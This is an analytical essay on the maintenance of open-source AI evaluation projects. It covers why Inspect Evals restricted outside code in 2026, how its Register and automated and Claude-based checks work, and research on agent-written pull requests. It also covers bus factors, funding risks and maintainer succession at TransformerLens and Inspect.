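### When does a contribution save time?

A contribution saves maintainers time if they would otherwise have done the work themselves and reviewing and fixing the contribution takes less time than writing it would have. Ordinary upkeep doesn't affect the comparison, because they would have had to maintain their own version too.

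In an invented example, a maintainer could port a benchmark in 30 hours, while an outsider's port takes the maintainers 8 hours to review and another 4 to repair. If the maintainers were going to port that benchmark anyway, the contribution saves them 18 hours. If they weren't, it adds 12 hours of work, plus maintenance for as long as they keep the port. The port may still be worth having because researchers want to use it, but then the maintainers are spending time to provide a service.

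A contributor should therefore find out what the maintainers already plan to do, which is easiest if they have listed it as an open issue. Over seven months, maintainers merged 56 of Duong's pull requests to Inspect and related projects, including 25 to Inspect Evals, where Duong worked on open issues when there was nothing else to do. Pull requests from someone who contributes that often also take less time to review, since nobody has to explain the project's conventions again.

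Some contributions reduce maintenance work. Once the GAIA data was in a standard format, nobody who used it had to maintain a loading script. Adding a test that catches a common fault, or letting users change a setting without editing the code, can prevent a series of bug reports.

A newcomer's first pull request often takes maintainers more time than it saves, since explaining a small fix may take longer than making it. The maintainer recovers that time only if the newcomer comes back and needs less help, as Fabian did after Meyer mentored him. When contributors leave after one pull request, the maintainers have spent time training someone whose skills may benefit another project. Coding agents also affect the balance because they reduce the contributor's effort much more than the reviewer's.

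## Why did Inspect Evals stop taking most code from outsiders?

Inspect Evals stopped accepting most outside code in two steps. In May 2026, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations and published their reasons. By late September, they had also stopped accepting fixes from anyone they hadn't approved in advance, but no published reason for this second change has been found.

### From open submissions to pre-approval

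| Date | Someone with a new evaluation | Someone with a fix for an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Before 8 May 2026 | Submits the code as a pull request | Submits a pull request |
| From 8 May 2026 | Hosts the code and lists it on the Register | Submits a pull request |
| By 25 September 2026 | Hosts the code and lists it on the Register | Submits a pull request if pre-approved, otherwise opens an issue with logs |

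In a guide from late May, Inspect Evals still welcomed bug fixes and updates from everyone. Contributors could open an issue, assign it to themselves, make the change, and expect a review within a couple of days.

Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the package page for the 25 September release, limits code contributions to pre-approved contributors. The maintainers ask everyone else to report faults as issues and upload logs that demonstrate them, to help the maintainers work out each fault's severity and cause. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) still carried the same notice on 23 November.

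The second change therefore came between late May and 25 September. The notice includes neither a date nor a reason for it. The reasons given in May don't obviously apply, because they concerned new evaluations, and bug fixes don't enlarge the collection.

### Two conflicts in one package

Inspect Evals presented the May change as a way to resolve two conflicts that had worsened as the collection grew. The collection began in May 2024 as a few examples for Inspect. Two years later, it held more than 120 evaluations with over 200 tasks, all in one package.

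One conflict was between stable results and easy installation. Evaluations in one package have to share a single version of each dependency. Upgrading Hugging Face's `datasets` from version 3 to version 4 could break an older benchmark, but a newer one might need version 4. By September, Inspect Evals required at least version 4.8.5, so an evaluation that relied on the old behaviour could stay only if somebody rewrote it.

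Containers and virtual environments can keep each evaluation's packages separate, but the maintainers thought these tools made evaluations too awkward to run and develop. Sharing packages was also inconvenient. A full installation took about 10 GB, and in September one evaluation, sciknoweval, couldn't run on Python 3.13 because of a single package it relied on.

The other conflict was between reliable evaluations and easy submission. The maintainers believed they couldn't guarantee quality without thorough checks. But requiring all the reports and log analyses from every contributor made submission too hard, and they didn't think the process could keep up with the collection. They decided to accept more evaluations and tell users which quality checks each one had passed.

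The argument about installation is convincing, but it only supports installing evaluations separately. The maintainers could have split the collection into 120 small packages in the same repository and kept reviewing each one. The case for moving responsibility from the maintainers to the authors rests on the argument about submission, which is weaker because easier submission mainly benefits people who submit evaluations, while wrong scores harm the people who use them. Some government users were already repeating the project's checks in 2025 because they didn't trust the ports.

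The May explanation doesn't mention staffing or money, but it calls the single package unsustainable, presumably at least partly because of the workload. Arcadia Impact, which ran the project before Generality Labs, had reported in autumn 2025 that the growing number of users and contributors was creating more maintenance work, often reviews.

### How registration works

The author keeps the evaluation's code in a public GitHub repository. The repository needs a standard project file so that others can install the code, must list Inspect as a dependency, and must mark each task in the way Inspect requires. The author should also pin the version of any data the evaluation downloads.

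To list the evaluation, someone fills in a short file called eval.yaml. According to Inspect Evals' guide to the Register, this file gives the title, a description, the address of the repository, the location of each task and one exact commit. Git, which tracks changes to the code, identifies a commit by a 40-character string calculated from its contents, so the author can't alter the listed version unnoticed. A program uses the file to generate a page with commands for copying the repository at that commit, installing it and running it.

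When an author improves an evaluation, its listing stays on the old commit until somebody updates it. According to the guide, updating the commit is a sign to users that the author vouches for the new version. Before May, the maintainers did much of this vouching themselves when they merged a port.

Automated checks run on every submission. They confirm that:

- the file has the right format;
- the repository is public and contains the commit;
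- the evaluation's name and task names aren't already in use;
- the pull request adds no more than ten evaluations.

The author has to fix any failure, since maintainers can't override these checks.

Claude then reviews new listings and significant changes to existing ones. It checks that the named tasks exist, that each builds an Inspect task with a dataset and a scorer, and that the title and description match the code. It also looks for dangerous code, such as programs that steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or run a model's code on the user's computer without a sandbox. If Claude blocks a submission, the author can appeal, and a maintainer can waive the block.

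According to the June guide, authors list an evaluation through a pull request, but according to the project's background page, they use an issue form. The form may matter more since September. The notice about pre-approved contributors doesn't mention the Register, but the same page still invites people to add evaluations to it.

### What the checks don't cover

One of Claude's checks covers "runnability", but Claude reads the code without running it. None of the listed checks compares the evaluation's scores with published ones.

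An author could submit a test whose scorer rejects right answers that end in a line break. The file could be in order, the commit could exist, the task could have a dataset and a scorer, the description could be accurate, and the code could contain nothing dangerous. Claude might notice the fault, but looking for it isn't one of the review's stated tasks. The evaluation could then go on the Register and give every model that adds line breaks far too low a score.

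A listing can include a table of results, which would help a careful reader. But a change to the results alone doesn't trigger Claude's review. The results may also come from an earlier commit than the listed one, although the file can record which commit produced them.

Even with the commit fixed, an evaluation's scores can change if the author hasn't pinned the packages it installs. The background page requires authors to pin outside data, but the guide lists no check for this. If the author deletes the repository, the listing no longer points to any code.

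The project's guidelines on validity and scoring still exist, but authors don't have to follow them to be listed. Generality Labs offers a template with its old checklist and best practices, which authors can use to review their own work. In June the maintainers planned to show how well each listing met these standards and were considering minimum standards for admission. Either would help, especially if users could see whether anyone had compared the scores with a reference and read the logs.

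The old process let faults through too, but somebody other than the author had at least run the code and looked at the results.

### The helm/charts precedent

The maintainers compared their move with one made by Helm, a tool for installing applications on Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers. Helm charts, each a package of instructions for installing one application, used to share a repository called helm/charts. After that repository grew too large to sustain, the charts moved to separate repositories, and a central site called Artifact Hub helps people find them. The maintainers also mention the Terraform Registry and Docker Official Images as projects that had faced similar problems.

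The comparison with Helm supports the argument about installation, because charts and evaluations both depend on other software that keeps changing, and a central team can't easily keep hundreds of them compatible. Helm also shows that people can still find packages through a shared catalogue after the code has moved elsewhere.

The comparison with charts is less helpful on quality. A faulty chart will often keep the application from starting, so whoever installed it will notice, but a faulty evaluation can run normally and produce a believable number. Chart publishers also often have a product they want others to install, which gives them a reason to keep the chart working, whereas researchers who publish a benchmark may have moved on to another paper by the time it breaks. A catalogue of evaluations therefore probably needs more checking than a catalogue of charts. The maintainers offer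 no evidence about how the quality of charts changed after the move.

### How Inspect Evals uses coding agents

The maintainers encouraged contributors to use coding agents and didn't object to AI-written code. They thought agents currently work best in "centaur" mode, with a person and an AI working together. They based this on their own experience and said it might not hold for future agents.

The rules required contributors to test the code and answer human reviewers themselves. If an agent opened a pull request, it had to stay a draft until the contributor had reviewed it. Agents could write the description and answer comments from automated reviewers. In return, the maintainers promised to label their own AI-written comments. They were happy to read AI-generated code that met their standards, but they didn't want to talk to an unlabelled AI.

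Inspect Evals also wrote procedures for the agents. In one, from its March instructions, an agent goes through the quality checklist and rates its confidence that it understands each item. It fixes the items it rates high, tries to fix the medium ones and records its questions in a file for a person to read, and leaves the low ones alone. In another, an agent collects the project's conventions and common mistakes from old pull requests and review comments. Other agents read that collection before they change any code, so reviewers don't have to explain the same things as often.

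The maintainers also asked contributors to act on the automated reviewer's comments where possible, which could save a person from pointing out a missing test or a badly named variable. The April checklist limited the agent to checks it could do by reading the code, without running the evaluation, so a maintainer still had to decide whether the port worked.

Jay Bailey wrote under the MORU announcement that the agent work had taken up most of his time that quarter. This shows that agents were a priority for the project in early 2026, but not that they were connected to the decision to stop taking most outside code. The May explanation contains no complaint about AI-written submissions.

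### Agent-written pull requests in other projects

Research on other open-source projects shows how pull requests from agents have fared there, though it can't show why Inspect Evals stopped taking most outside code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) gives counts for 256 repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people. Maintainers merged 2,302 of the 4,563 from agents (50%) and 2,386 of the 3,132 from people (76%). Rates vary with the sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted 68.2% of agent pull requests in the quarter with the highest rate among those it compares.

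People and agents may have attempted different jobs, so the 26-point gap doesn't measure code quality. Some gap remains in closer comparisons, though. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same authors and projects. It also reports that when researchers classified rejected agent pull requests by hand, most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed.

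*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) suggests that the difference arises before approval. Its larger sample covers 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests from five repositories in the first half of 2025. Agents' pull requests won third-party approval less often, but approved pull requests from agents and humans were equally likely to be merged. The agents' code may have been worse, or reviewers may not have wanted to spend time on an agent's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 717 manually inspected pull requests, likewise warns against judging an agent's ability by its merge rate. Contributors in late 2026 were also using newer agents than those sampled in early 2025.

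Pull requests from agents don't necessarily create work for human reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 of them in popular repositories, and 84% had no recorded review or only reviews from other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

AI-generated code seems to take people slightly longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. That increase alone wouldn't overwhelm a project, and the volume of pull requests matters far more. If agents also led people to submit twice as many pull requests, and all of them were AI-generated, the number of review rounds would rise by about 124%.

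Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience, from 31 countries. Most didn't treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a pull request. They wanted a limited change with a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, a contributor who answered questions, and someone who would take responsibility after the merge. Reviewers may behave differently from their survey answers when they have 40 pull requests waiting.

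Newcomers seem to have suffered from the pressure on reviewers. According to Rahman and colleagues, an analysis of 294 repositories in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% below its estimated level without the influx of AI-generated contributions. If maintainers would otherwise have merged 50 of 100 such pull requests, they merged about 41. Some of the missing nine may have been poor, but careful newcomers can have their work rejected too. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) records cases in the Python projects Flask and pandas in which maintainers gave no reason except that the work looked AI-generated.

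### Other projects that restricted outside code

Ghostty, tldraw and curl were among several projects that tightened their rules in January 2026, according to CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. The drawing library tldraw began automatically closing all outside pull requests. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the project calling this a temporary policy until GitHub had better tools for managing contributions. The data-transfer tool curl stopped paying rewards for security reports. It had paid out $86,000 over six years, according to RedMonk.

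GitHub soon added such tools. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes settings that let a project turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators. Later settings limit pull requests from people without write access but exempt trusted contributors. GitHub gave the rise of AI-assisted pull requests as one reason. The paper also describes four of the projects in the table, and the last row comes from Godot's policy (2026).

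| Project | Rule for outside code | What outsiders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | By invitation only | Report and analyse problems |
| Ladybird, a web browser | No public pull requests | Report bugs, test, join technical discussions |
| Symfony Language Tools | No pull requests | Open issues and explain their context |
| Ghostty, a terminal program | A maintainer must vouch for first-time contributors | Open issues, ask for someone to vouch for them |
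| Godot, a game engine | People with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission for new features or major restructuring | Fix bugs, improve documentation |

AI isn't necessarily the main reason for all of these rules. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), Ladybird's policy doesn't show that AI was its only cause. Godot's maintainers were short of reviewers long before coding agents became common. They also say that reviewing AI-generated work is demoralising, because they put up with tedious reviews partly to teach people who might later become maintainers, and a model doesn't learn from their comments.

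Robles and German are most interested in projects whose maintainers use coding agents heavily but refuse other people's code. They argue that once a maintainer understands a problem, directing an agent to solve it can take less effort than reviewing an outsider's solution. If a port would take a maintainer 30 hours to write, and an outsider's version takes 12 hours to review and repair, accepting the outsider's version saves the maintainer 18 hours. But if an agent cuts the writing to 10 hours, including checking the result, accepting the outsider's version takes the maintainer 2 hours longer.

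The September policy of Inspect Evals resembles this pattern because the project encourages agents and asks outsiders for evidence of faults instead of fixes. But Inspect Evals isn't one of the five examples that Robles and German list, and the resemblance doesn't show why the project adopted the policy.

Most written AI policies are more permissive. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies, most of them from very popular repositories, and found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. About two thirds required a high level of human involvement. However, a project can accept AI-written code from a few trusted people and still refuse all code from strangers. In *You can contribute if you* (2026), 30 projects, or 88% of those that regulate AI contributions, cite the burden on maintainers and the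 effort of reviewing code.

An evaluation library can keep accepting outside code. In June 2026, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness still invited pull requests for new tasks, though that doesn't show how quickly its maintainers answered or how many ports they turned down.

### Was the Register a good trade?

The Register makes sharing an evaluation much easier. An author who already has working Inspect code needs to write one short file, and the evaluation no longer has to be famous, unsaturated or published by a well-known group. The author can also fix a bug in their own repository without waiting for the Inspect Evals team, although the listing then has to be updated.

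The maintainers no longer have to do the long review or most of the upkeep for each new evaluation. They still have to maintain the 120 or so that were already in the package, which they promised would continue to work as before. Somebody also has to read the issues and logs that outsiders submit. People can generate bug reports with AI as easily as code, as curl's maintainers discovered. Asking for logs helps because a log contains something specific to check.

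Users take on some of the work that maintainers no longer do. In a hypothetical Register of 100 evaluations, each takes ten hours to check thoroughly. Ninety have one careful user each, and ten popular ones have 15 each. If the maintainers check everything, they spend 1,000 hours. If they check nothing and every careful user starts from scratch, users spend 2,400 hours, including 1,500 on the popular ten. The best arrangement in this example is for the maintainers to spend 100 hours checking the popular ten and for users to spend 900 hours checking the rest.

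This suggests that a register with few entry requirements can work well if the maintainers also pick out the most used evaluations and check their scores. Otherwise, organisations would again duplicate one another's work, which Inspect Evals was created to prevent. Users could share the results of their own checks, but they would need somewhere to publish them and a reason to do so.

The effect on newcomers depends on what they want to do. The engineer who ported MORU could still build it from the template with a coding agent and get it listed. He would keep control of his code, but he would have no assurance of the detailed human review he got from Bailey. That may be a small loss for someone who has coded professionally for years, but a student would miss the review more.

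The September policy is harder on people without an evaluation of their own. Someone who wanted to start as Duong did, by working through open issues, could now only report faults. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors like this were 49% of all contributors but made only 1.7% of the commits. Their share of commits was probably higher in Inspect Evals, where one outsider could supply a whole benchmark.

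Running an evaluation, reading its logs and tracing a wrong score to its cause is still useful work and takes much of the same skill as fixing the code. It could help maintainers decide whom to approve. Ghostty tells newcomers to find a maintainer who will vouch for them, and Godot lets them start with bug fixes and documentation. The Inspect Evals notice doesn't explain how to become pre-approved, although the page invites people to get in touch.

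## What happens when a key maintainer or funder leaves?

TransformerLens has changed its primary maintainer three times, a second organisation now backs Inspect, and a new nonprofit has taken over Inspect Evals. All three projects survived these changes and were still active in autumn 2026. But at least two of the new TransformerLens maintainers were found through personal connections, and Inspect Evals had to ask donors for help after one government contract shrank.

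### Computing a bus factor

To calculate a bus factor, which most researchers call a truck factor, one needs a rule for deciding who knows which code. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) give each developer a score for each file. If a developer has changed the file D times and other people have changed it A times, the score is

3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + A),

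where F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. The developer counts as an author of the file if the score is at least 3.293 and is also more than three quarters of the highest score anyone has for that file.

Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it five times, Ben changes it ten times, and Cai changes it once. Ana scores 4.41, Ben 4.31 and Cai 2.57, so Ana and Ben are both authors and Cai isn't.

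The bus factor algorithm removes the person who is an author of the most files, then repeats this until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The bus factor is the number of people removed.

For example, take a project with ten files. Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, Cai of file 9 and Dee of file 10. Removing Ana leaves files 1 to 4 without an author, but the other six still have one. Removing Ben as well leaves eight files without an author, so the bus factor is 2.

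Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects and found a bus factor of 1 for 34% of them and 2 for another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57. They then asked developers whether their project would be in trouble without the people the method had identified. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least partly, those of 27 disagreed, and five answers were unclear. Most who disagreed and gave a reason thought somebody else could take over.

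Some developers also objected that the list included founders who had moved on. The formula gives a lot of weight to creating a file, so someone who created a file and changed it once still counts as an author after another person has changed it 11 times.

A simpler version of the bus factor is the smallest number of people who made half the commits. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) applies it to 189.9 million projects. The result depends on recognising when two accounts belong to one person, and merging duplicate accounts raised the share of projects that rest on a single developer from 90.15% to 96.48%, though most public projects are tiny. Applying the same rule to pull requests gives Inspect a bus factor of 2 in September 2025, because Allaire's two accounts made up less than half of the total and adding dragonstyle's brought the share above half. TransformerLens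 also gets 2 for the releases from 2.9.0 to 2.15.1, but one of the two people was a newcomer, so a count over a short period is weak evidence of who understands the whole library.

### How often do projects lose everyone?

The same group later followed 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 315 of them (16%) had lost every key developer at some point (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*). Of those, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that someone new learned enough of the code to count as a key developer.

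In 86% of the recoveries, only one person took over. The new key developers were all earlier contributors in 52% of the recovered projects, all newcomers in 41%, and a mix of both in the rest. Recovery seems most likely soon after the departure, since 64% of the recoveries happened within a year and only 2% in the fourth year.

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular, and found far worse outcomes. About 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered.

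The difference in popularity probably explains part of the gap, but the definitions also matter. The 2019 study counted a developer as having left if their last commit was at least a year older than the project's latest one. A project where everyone stopped work on the same day would therefore not count as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted any developer who made no commits for a year as having left, which would include projects that stopped completely. If so, the 41% recovery rate is too high, because it leaves out many projects that had nobody left to revive them.

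The studies' findings on age also conflict. In the 2019 study, projects that recovered were younger than the others when they lost their developers, but in the larger study they were older. Age is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether TransformerLens would survive such a loss.

Having many users is a better reason for optimism. The 2019 study surveyed 33 people who had helped revive a project, and 17 of the 32 who explained why said they were using the project. Organisations such as METR and Apollo, which have built their own work on Inspect, would have the same reason to keep maintaining it.

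### What the number leaves out

A bus factor doesn't measure who has permission to publish releases. In the 2019 survey, five of the 27 people who answered a question about barriers had struggled to get access to the main repository, in some cases because the old maintainers had disappeared. Anyone can copy open-source code and continue developing it, but users install these libraries by name from a package index. A successor who can't publish under that name would have to choose a new one and persuade users to switch.

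It is also a poor measure of design knowledge. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that the real danger was losing institutional memory, which no automatic method could measure unless all of a project's communication was public. Someone can change many files without learning why the project works as it does. For example, degenfabian's nine pull requests replacing a function for multiplying arrays would raise that account's score in several TransformerLens files, but the work doesn't require knowing why the library folds layer norm.

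Asked what would soften the loss of key people, respondents to the 2016 survey mentioned documentation 36 times, an active community 15 times and automated tests 10 times. Homebrew-cask had already lost its only key author, but a developer said the project wasn't in trouble, thanks to thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to explain the rules to newcomers. This suggests that the long contributor guides for TransformerLens and Inspect Evals could also help those projects withstand the loss of a key maintainer.

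### Three handovers at TransformerLens

Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, and by early 2024 Joseph Bloom was maintaining it. In late March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer if he would like to take over. Meyer had almost 15 years of experience as a software engineer but had been heavily involved in AI safety for only about nine months. He began part-time at the start of April.

This handover shows the clearest sign of a gap in maintenance. Meyer cleared a backlog of pull requests in his first month, and it must have built up before he arrived. Bloom had also written SAELens, which may have taken up his time.

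Meyer received funding quickly. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* lists a $90,000 grant to him from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work, dated April 2024. The wiki also lists $30,000 in bridge funding, dated July 2025. If the stipend started in the month of the grant, it ran out about three months before the bridge funding. But the wiki collects its data from other sources, and its dates may not match when the payments began.

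The next change came during the redesign for version 3.0, when Meyer needed to step back and Jonah Larson replaced him as primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson had worked with Meyer in an earlier job and had learned about the library from him. He had followed the redesign since summer 2025 and contributed code since the autumn, so he had several months to learn the project before taking over. Version 3.0 came out in April. By mid-2026, the TransformerLens front page listed both men as maintainers, whereas an earlier copy had listed only Meyer.

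Projects in the 2019 study most often recovered through one earlier contributor taking over, as Larson did. But TransformerLens was never without a maintainer, because Meyer found a successor first.

Recruitment relied heavily on personal contacts, which is less reassuring. Bloom approached Meyer in conversation, and Meyer brought in a former colleague. Robles and German warn that when insiders decide who may write code, they tend to choose people like themselves, which narrows the group that future maintainers come from. Their warning is about projects that restrict outside code, but TransformerLens accepted pull requests from anyone and still found its last two primary maintainers this way. Equally capable people without such contacts may never be asked.

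Former maintainers have also stayed in the field. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at AISI, according to *Joseph Bloom*, a profile from the AI safety training programme MATS. He is still listed as a maintainer of SAELens. Nanda no longer works on TransformerLens, but he later helped pay for Meyer's time. Successors can probably still ask former maintainers about their old design decisions.

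### Inspect moves with its creator

JJ Allaire founded RStudio (now Posit), which makes tools for data scientists. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) says he developed Inspect during a sabbatical with UK AISI. In November 2024, Allaire's *Case Study* (2024) described him as a staff engineer at AISI who led the project. By June 2026, AISI was introducing him as the creator of Inspect and a founder at Meridian Labs.

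The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also changed the credit for Inspect on its welcome page. An older version named only AISI, and the newer one names Meridian Labs too. On 7 October 2026, AISI released a tool for reading long records of agent evaluations, with Meridian Labs' support. AISI's *Transect* (2026) explains that the tool is built on Inspect Scout, the program that Inspect Evals used to search its logs.

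Allaire seems to have changed employers without leaving the project. The number of issues and pull requests roughly tripled between September 2025 and October 2026, so the change can't have slowed Inspect much. Apollo had trusted Allaire's team to maintain Inspect for at least a few years, and so far the team has done so.

Having two organisations support Inspect should help if either cuts its budget, provided the other can afford to continue alone. It protects Inspect less against losing Allaire. If he still does as much of the work as he did in 2025, much of the knowledge has moved with him from one organisation to the other. AISI could carry on without him only if enough of its own engineers understood the core code.

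### One contract for a whole team

Inspect Evals had several engineers, so losing any one of them was unlikely to stop it. But AISI's contract with Arcadia Impact paid for most of their work. By September 2025, Arcadia had delivered work worth about £110,000 and had sometimes also paid contractors with its own money.

The autumn 2025 contract reduced the team from 1.5 full-time-equivalent posts to 1.2. Arcadia attributed the reduction to budget constraints and a new requirement to pay VAT out of the contract. It said that without another $50,000 it would have to cut either engineering or management. Cutting engineering would nearly halt most reviews and bug fixes.

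Donors provided the $50,000, which was meant to last until November and give Arcadia time to find long-term funding. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a large funder.

In early 2026, Jay Bailey wrote that Arcadia still ran Inspect Evals under contract to AISI, but that a restructure was under way and he wasn't sure how it would turn out. By 25 September, Generality Labs was maintaining the project. Inspect Evals credits AISI, Arcadia and the Vector Institute with contributions to its founding, but its short history doesn't explain the handover. The order of events would fit either a funding problem or a planned move into a separate organisation. It also doesn't show whether the large funder that Hobbhahn wanted ever appeared.

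Relying on one funder can be riskier than relying on a few people. Suppose a project has four engineers, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all four leave is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a single contract pays all of them and has a 10% chance of ending that year, the chance of losing the whole team rises to about 10%. Hiring a fifth engineer on the same contract would barely change that. A second funder who could support the team alone, with the same 10% chance of stopping, would reduce it to about 1% if the two funders decided independently.

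Funders in a small field don't decide independently, though. Nanda said that evaluations weren't his area and based his judgement partly on endorsements and on which organisations used Inspect. He has also helped fund both Inspect Evals and TransformerLens, so if he stopped supporting this kind of software, both would lose a donor who had filled funding gaps.

The 2019 study includes a possible example of a project losing its key developers and its funding together. The Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, had a bus factor of 6. The website and social media accounts of a nonprofit that had supported the project became inactive in 2014, and all six key developers had left by June 2015. The timing doesn't prove that the two events were linked, but if the developers left because they lost that support, a bus factor of 6 would have given little warning.

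A project can also decline when a company stops supporting it. The 2016 study describes PocketHub, an Android app for using GitHub that the company originally made. One GitHub employee was the author of 78% of its files. After GitHub stopped maintaining the app, three people kept working on it alongside their jobs, but it became almost inactive.

Stable funding can also make losing individual developers less serious. A developer of IPython, a tool for interactive programming, told the researchers that if its four main developers left, the project would hire others. Generality Labs could also hire replacements for Inspect Evals if it has the money, though they would still need time to learn the code.

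### From volunteer to maintainer

Matt Fisher started as a volunteer in July 2024 and was the main senior engineer on Inspect Evals by January 2025. Arcadia's contract with AISI began that month, so there was now money to pay him.

Recruiting this way costs little. Arcadia could judge Fisher by his work on the project, and he could find out whether he liked it before taking on paid hours. But he already had 20 years of experience as a software engineer, and Larson and Meyer were also experienced professionals when they took over TransformerLens. These cases suggest that volunteering can let a good engineer move into AI safety quickly. They are much weaker evidence of whether a student can become a maintainer in six months, and they don't show how many volunteers hoped for a similar job and didn't get one.

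Anthony Duong, who went from a course project on TransformerLens to maintaining SAELens, may be a better example for people with less open-source experience. That route took longer, but the training was spread across several projects, so no single project had to provide all the time or money for it.

Bailey, by contrast, had spent 20 months as a research engineer at AISI before Arcadia hired him to lead the technical work on Inspect Evals. Hiring can fill a gap faster than waiting for volunteers, and in this case it brought in someone who already knew what a demanding user needed. But it requires a salary, so it is hardest to do when funding is short.

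In the 2019 survey, 12 of 29 people who had taken over projects said that friendly and active owners or members had made their contributions easier. The most common barrier was lack of time, mentioned by seven of 27. Four named the need to keep old features working, which Larson also had to do when he renamed parts of TransformerLens. If a project waits until its maintainer is exhausted before looking for a replacement, it loses much of the help that a successor would find most useful.

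The pre-approval rule at Inspect Evals makes Fisher's route harder to repeat, because newcomers can no longer show what they can do by sending a fix. Robles and German argue that this problem can go unnoticed for years, because a small team using agents may produce as much code as before while nobody new is learning to run the project. They want projects to treat training successors as a job in itself. They don't recommend reopening pull requests to everyone, since that would bring back the reviewing burden.

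Inspect Evals could prepare future maintainers by approving a few people each year who have traced difficult faults through its logs, then giving them small fixes with a named reviewer. Reviewing those fixes would take longer than having an agent write them, but the project would gain someone who might later take over.

### Do outside contributions raise the bus factor?

Outside contributors can help, but the calculated bus factor may rise when the project is no safer, or fall when contributors leave. The rows below illustrate this with the ten-file project, whose bus factor was 2. The outsiders do something different in each row.

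| What outsiders do | Files | Bus factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 |
| Ten people each add one file and remain available | 20 | 5 |
| Ten people each add one file and leave | 20 | 1 |
| One person becomes an author of files 1 to 4 and stays | 10 | 3 |

In the second row, 12 of the 20 files would still have an author if Ana and Ben left, and three more people would have to leave before fewer than half did. But files 1 to 8 would still be abandoned, as before. If everything else relies on the code in those files, the rise from 2 to 5 doesn't mean the project is safer.

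In the third row, the new files have no available author, so only half the project has anyone who knows it. Losing Ana alone would then leave most of the project without an available author. The 2016 method would give the same result for these two rows, because it doesn't check whether an author is still around.

Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had the same problem. Outside contributors had written thousands of installation recipes for it, each for a different program. Its bus factor was 250 when the recipes were counted, but only 2 for the core code alone. Ports in Inspect Evals resemble the recipes, since each is largely self-contained and its author may never touch the shared code. A hundred authors could therefore give the collection a high bus factor even if only two or three people understood its tests and releases.

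The last row is a real improvement because someone else now shares Ana's knowledge of the core. Outsiders are more likely to gain that knowledge if they stay for months and work on code that other people wrote. Larson did this before taking over TransformerLens. As senior engineer on Inspect Evals, Fisher worked on much more than any evaluations he had ported himself.

People who submit AI-written code may not learn much about it. A bus factor based on authorship would not reflect this, because authorship usually goes to whoever submitted the code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) uses an adapted version of the 2016 method to study how AI-generated code affects the bus factor. Someone who directs an agent and carefully checks its work can still learn a lot. But whoever submitted more than 25 TransformerLens adapters in one pull request, with Claude as co-author,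 may know each adapter less well than a separate contributor would have.

Because each author in the Register keeps their own repository, central maintainers have no extra code to learn, but many evaluations depend on one person or a small group. About 63% of the projects that Nourry and colleagues studied lost all their key developers within three years of starting. If the same happened to 100 listed evaluations and 27% of the affected ones recovered, 46 would end up with nobody who knew most of their code. That may be too pessimistic, since a finished benchmark can still work after a year without a commit. But when one of its dependencies changes, as Hugging Face's `datasets` package did, someone has to understand the code well enough to repair it.

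## Which tasks do outsiders complete reliably?

Outside contributors do best at fixing bugs they can reproduce and at adding code that hardly touches the rest of a project. Some have built substantial features, but usually after months of steady work on the same software. Both findings are based mainly on which pull requests maintainers merged, which is weak evidence that the work was finished properly.

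### What would "reliably" mean?

A merge shows that a maintainer thought a change was worth having, but not who made it ready to merge, since reviewers at Inspect Evals sometimes correct a contributor's pull request themselves. A stricter measure would count only pull requests that maintainers merged without rewriting them. The strictest would require that the code still be correct a year later.

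Which tasks outsiders seem to complete reliably can depend on the measure. Suppose outsiders submit 100 documentation fixes and 100 ports. Maintainers merge 55 of the fixes, all as written, and 50 are still accurate after a year. They merge 80 of the ports but rewrite parts of 40, and only 35 give correct scores a year later. Ports have the higher merge rate, but fewer of them are merged unchanged or still correct after a year.

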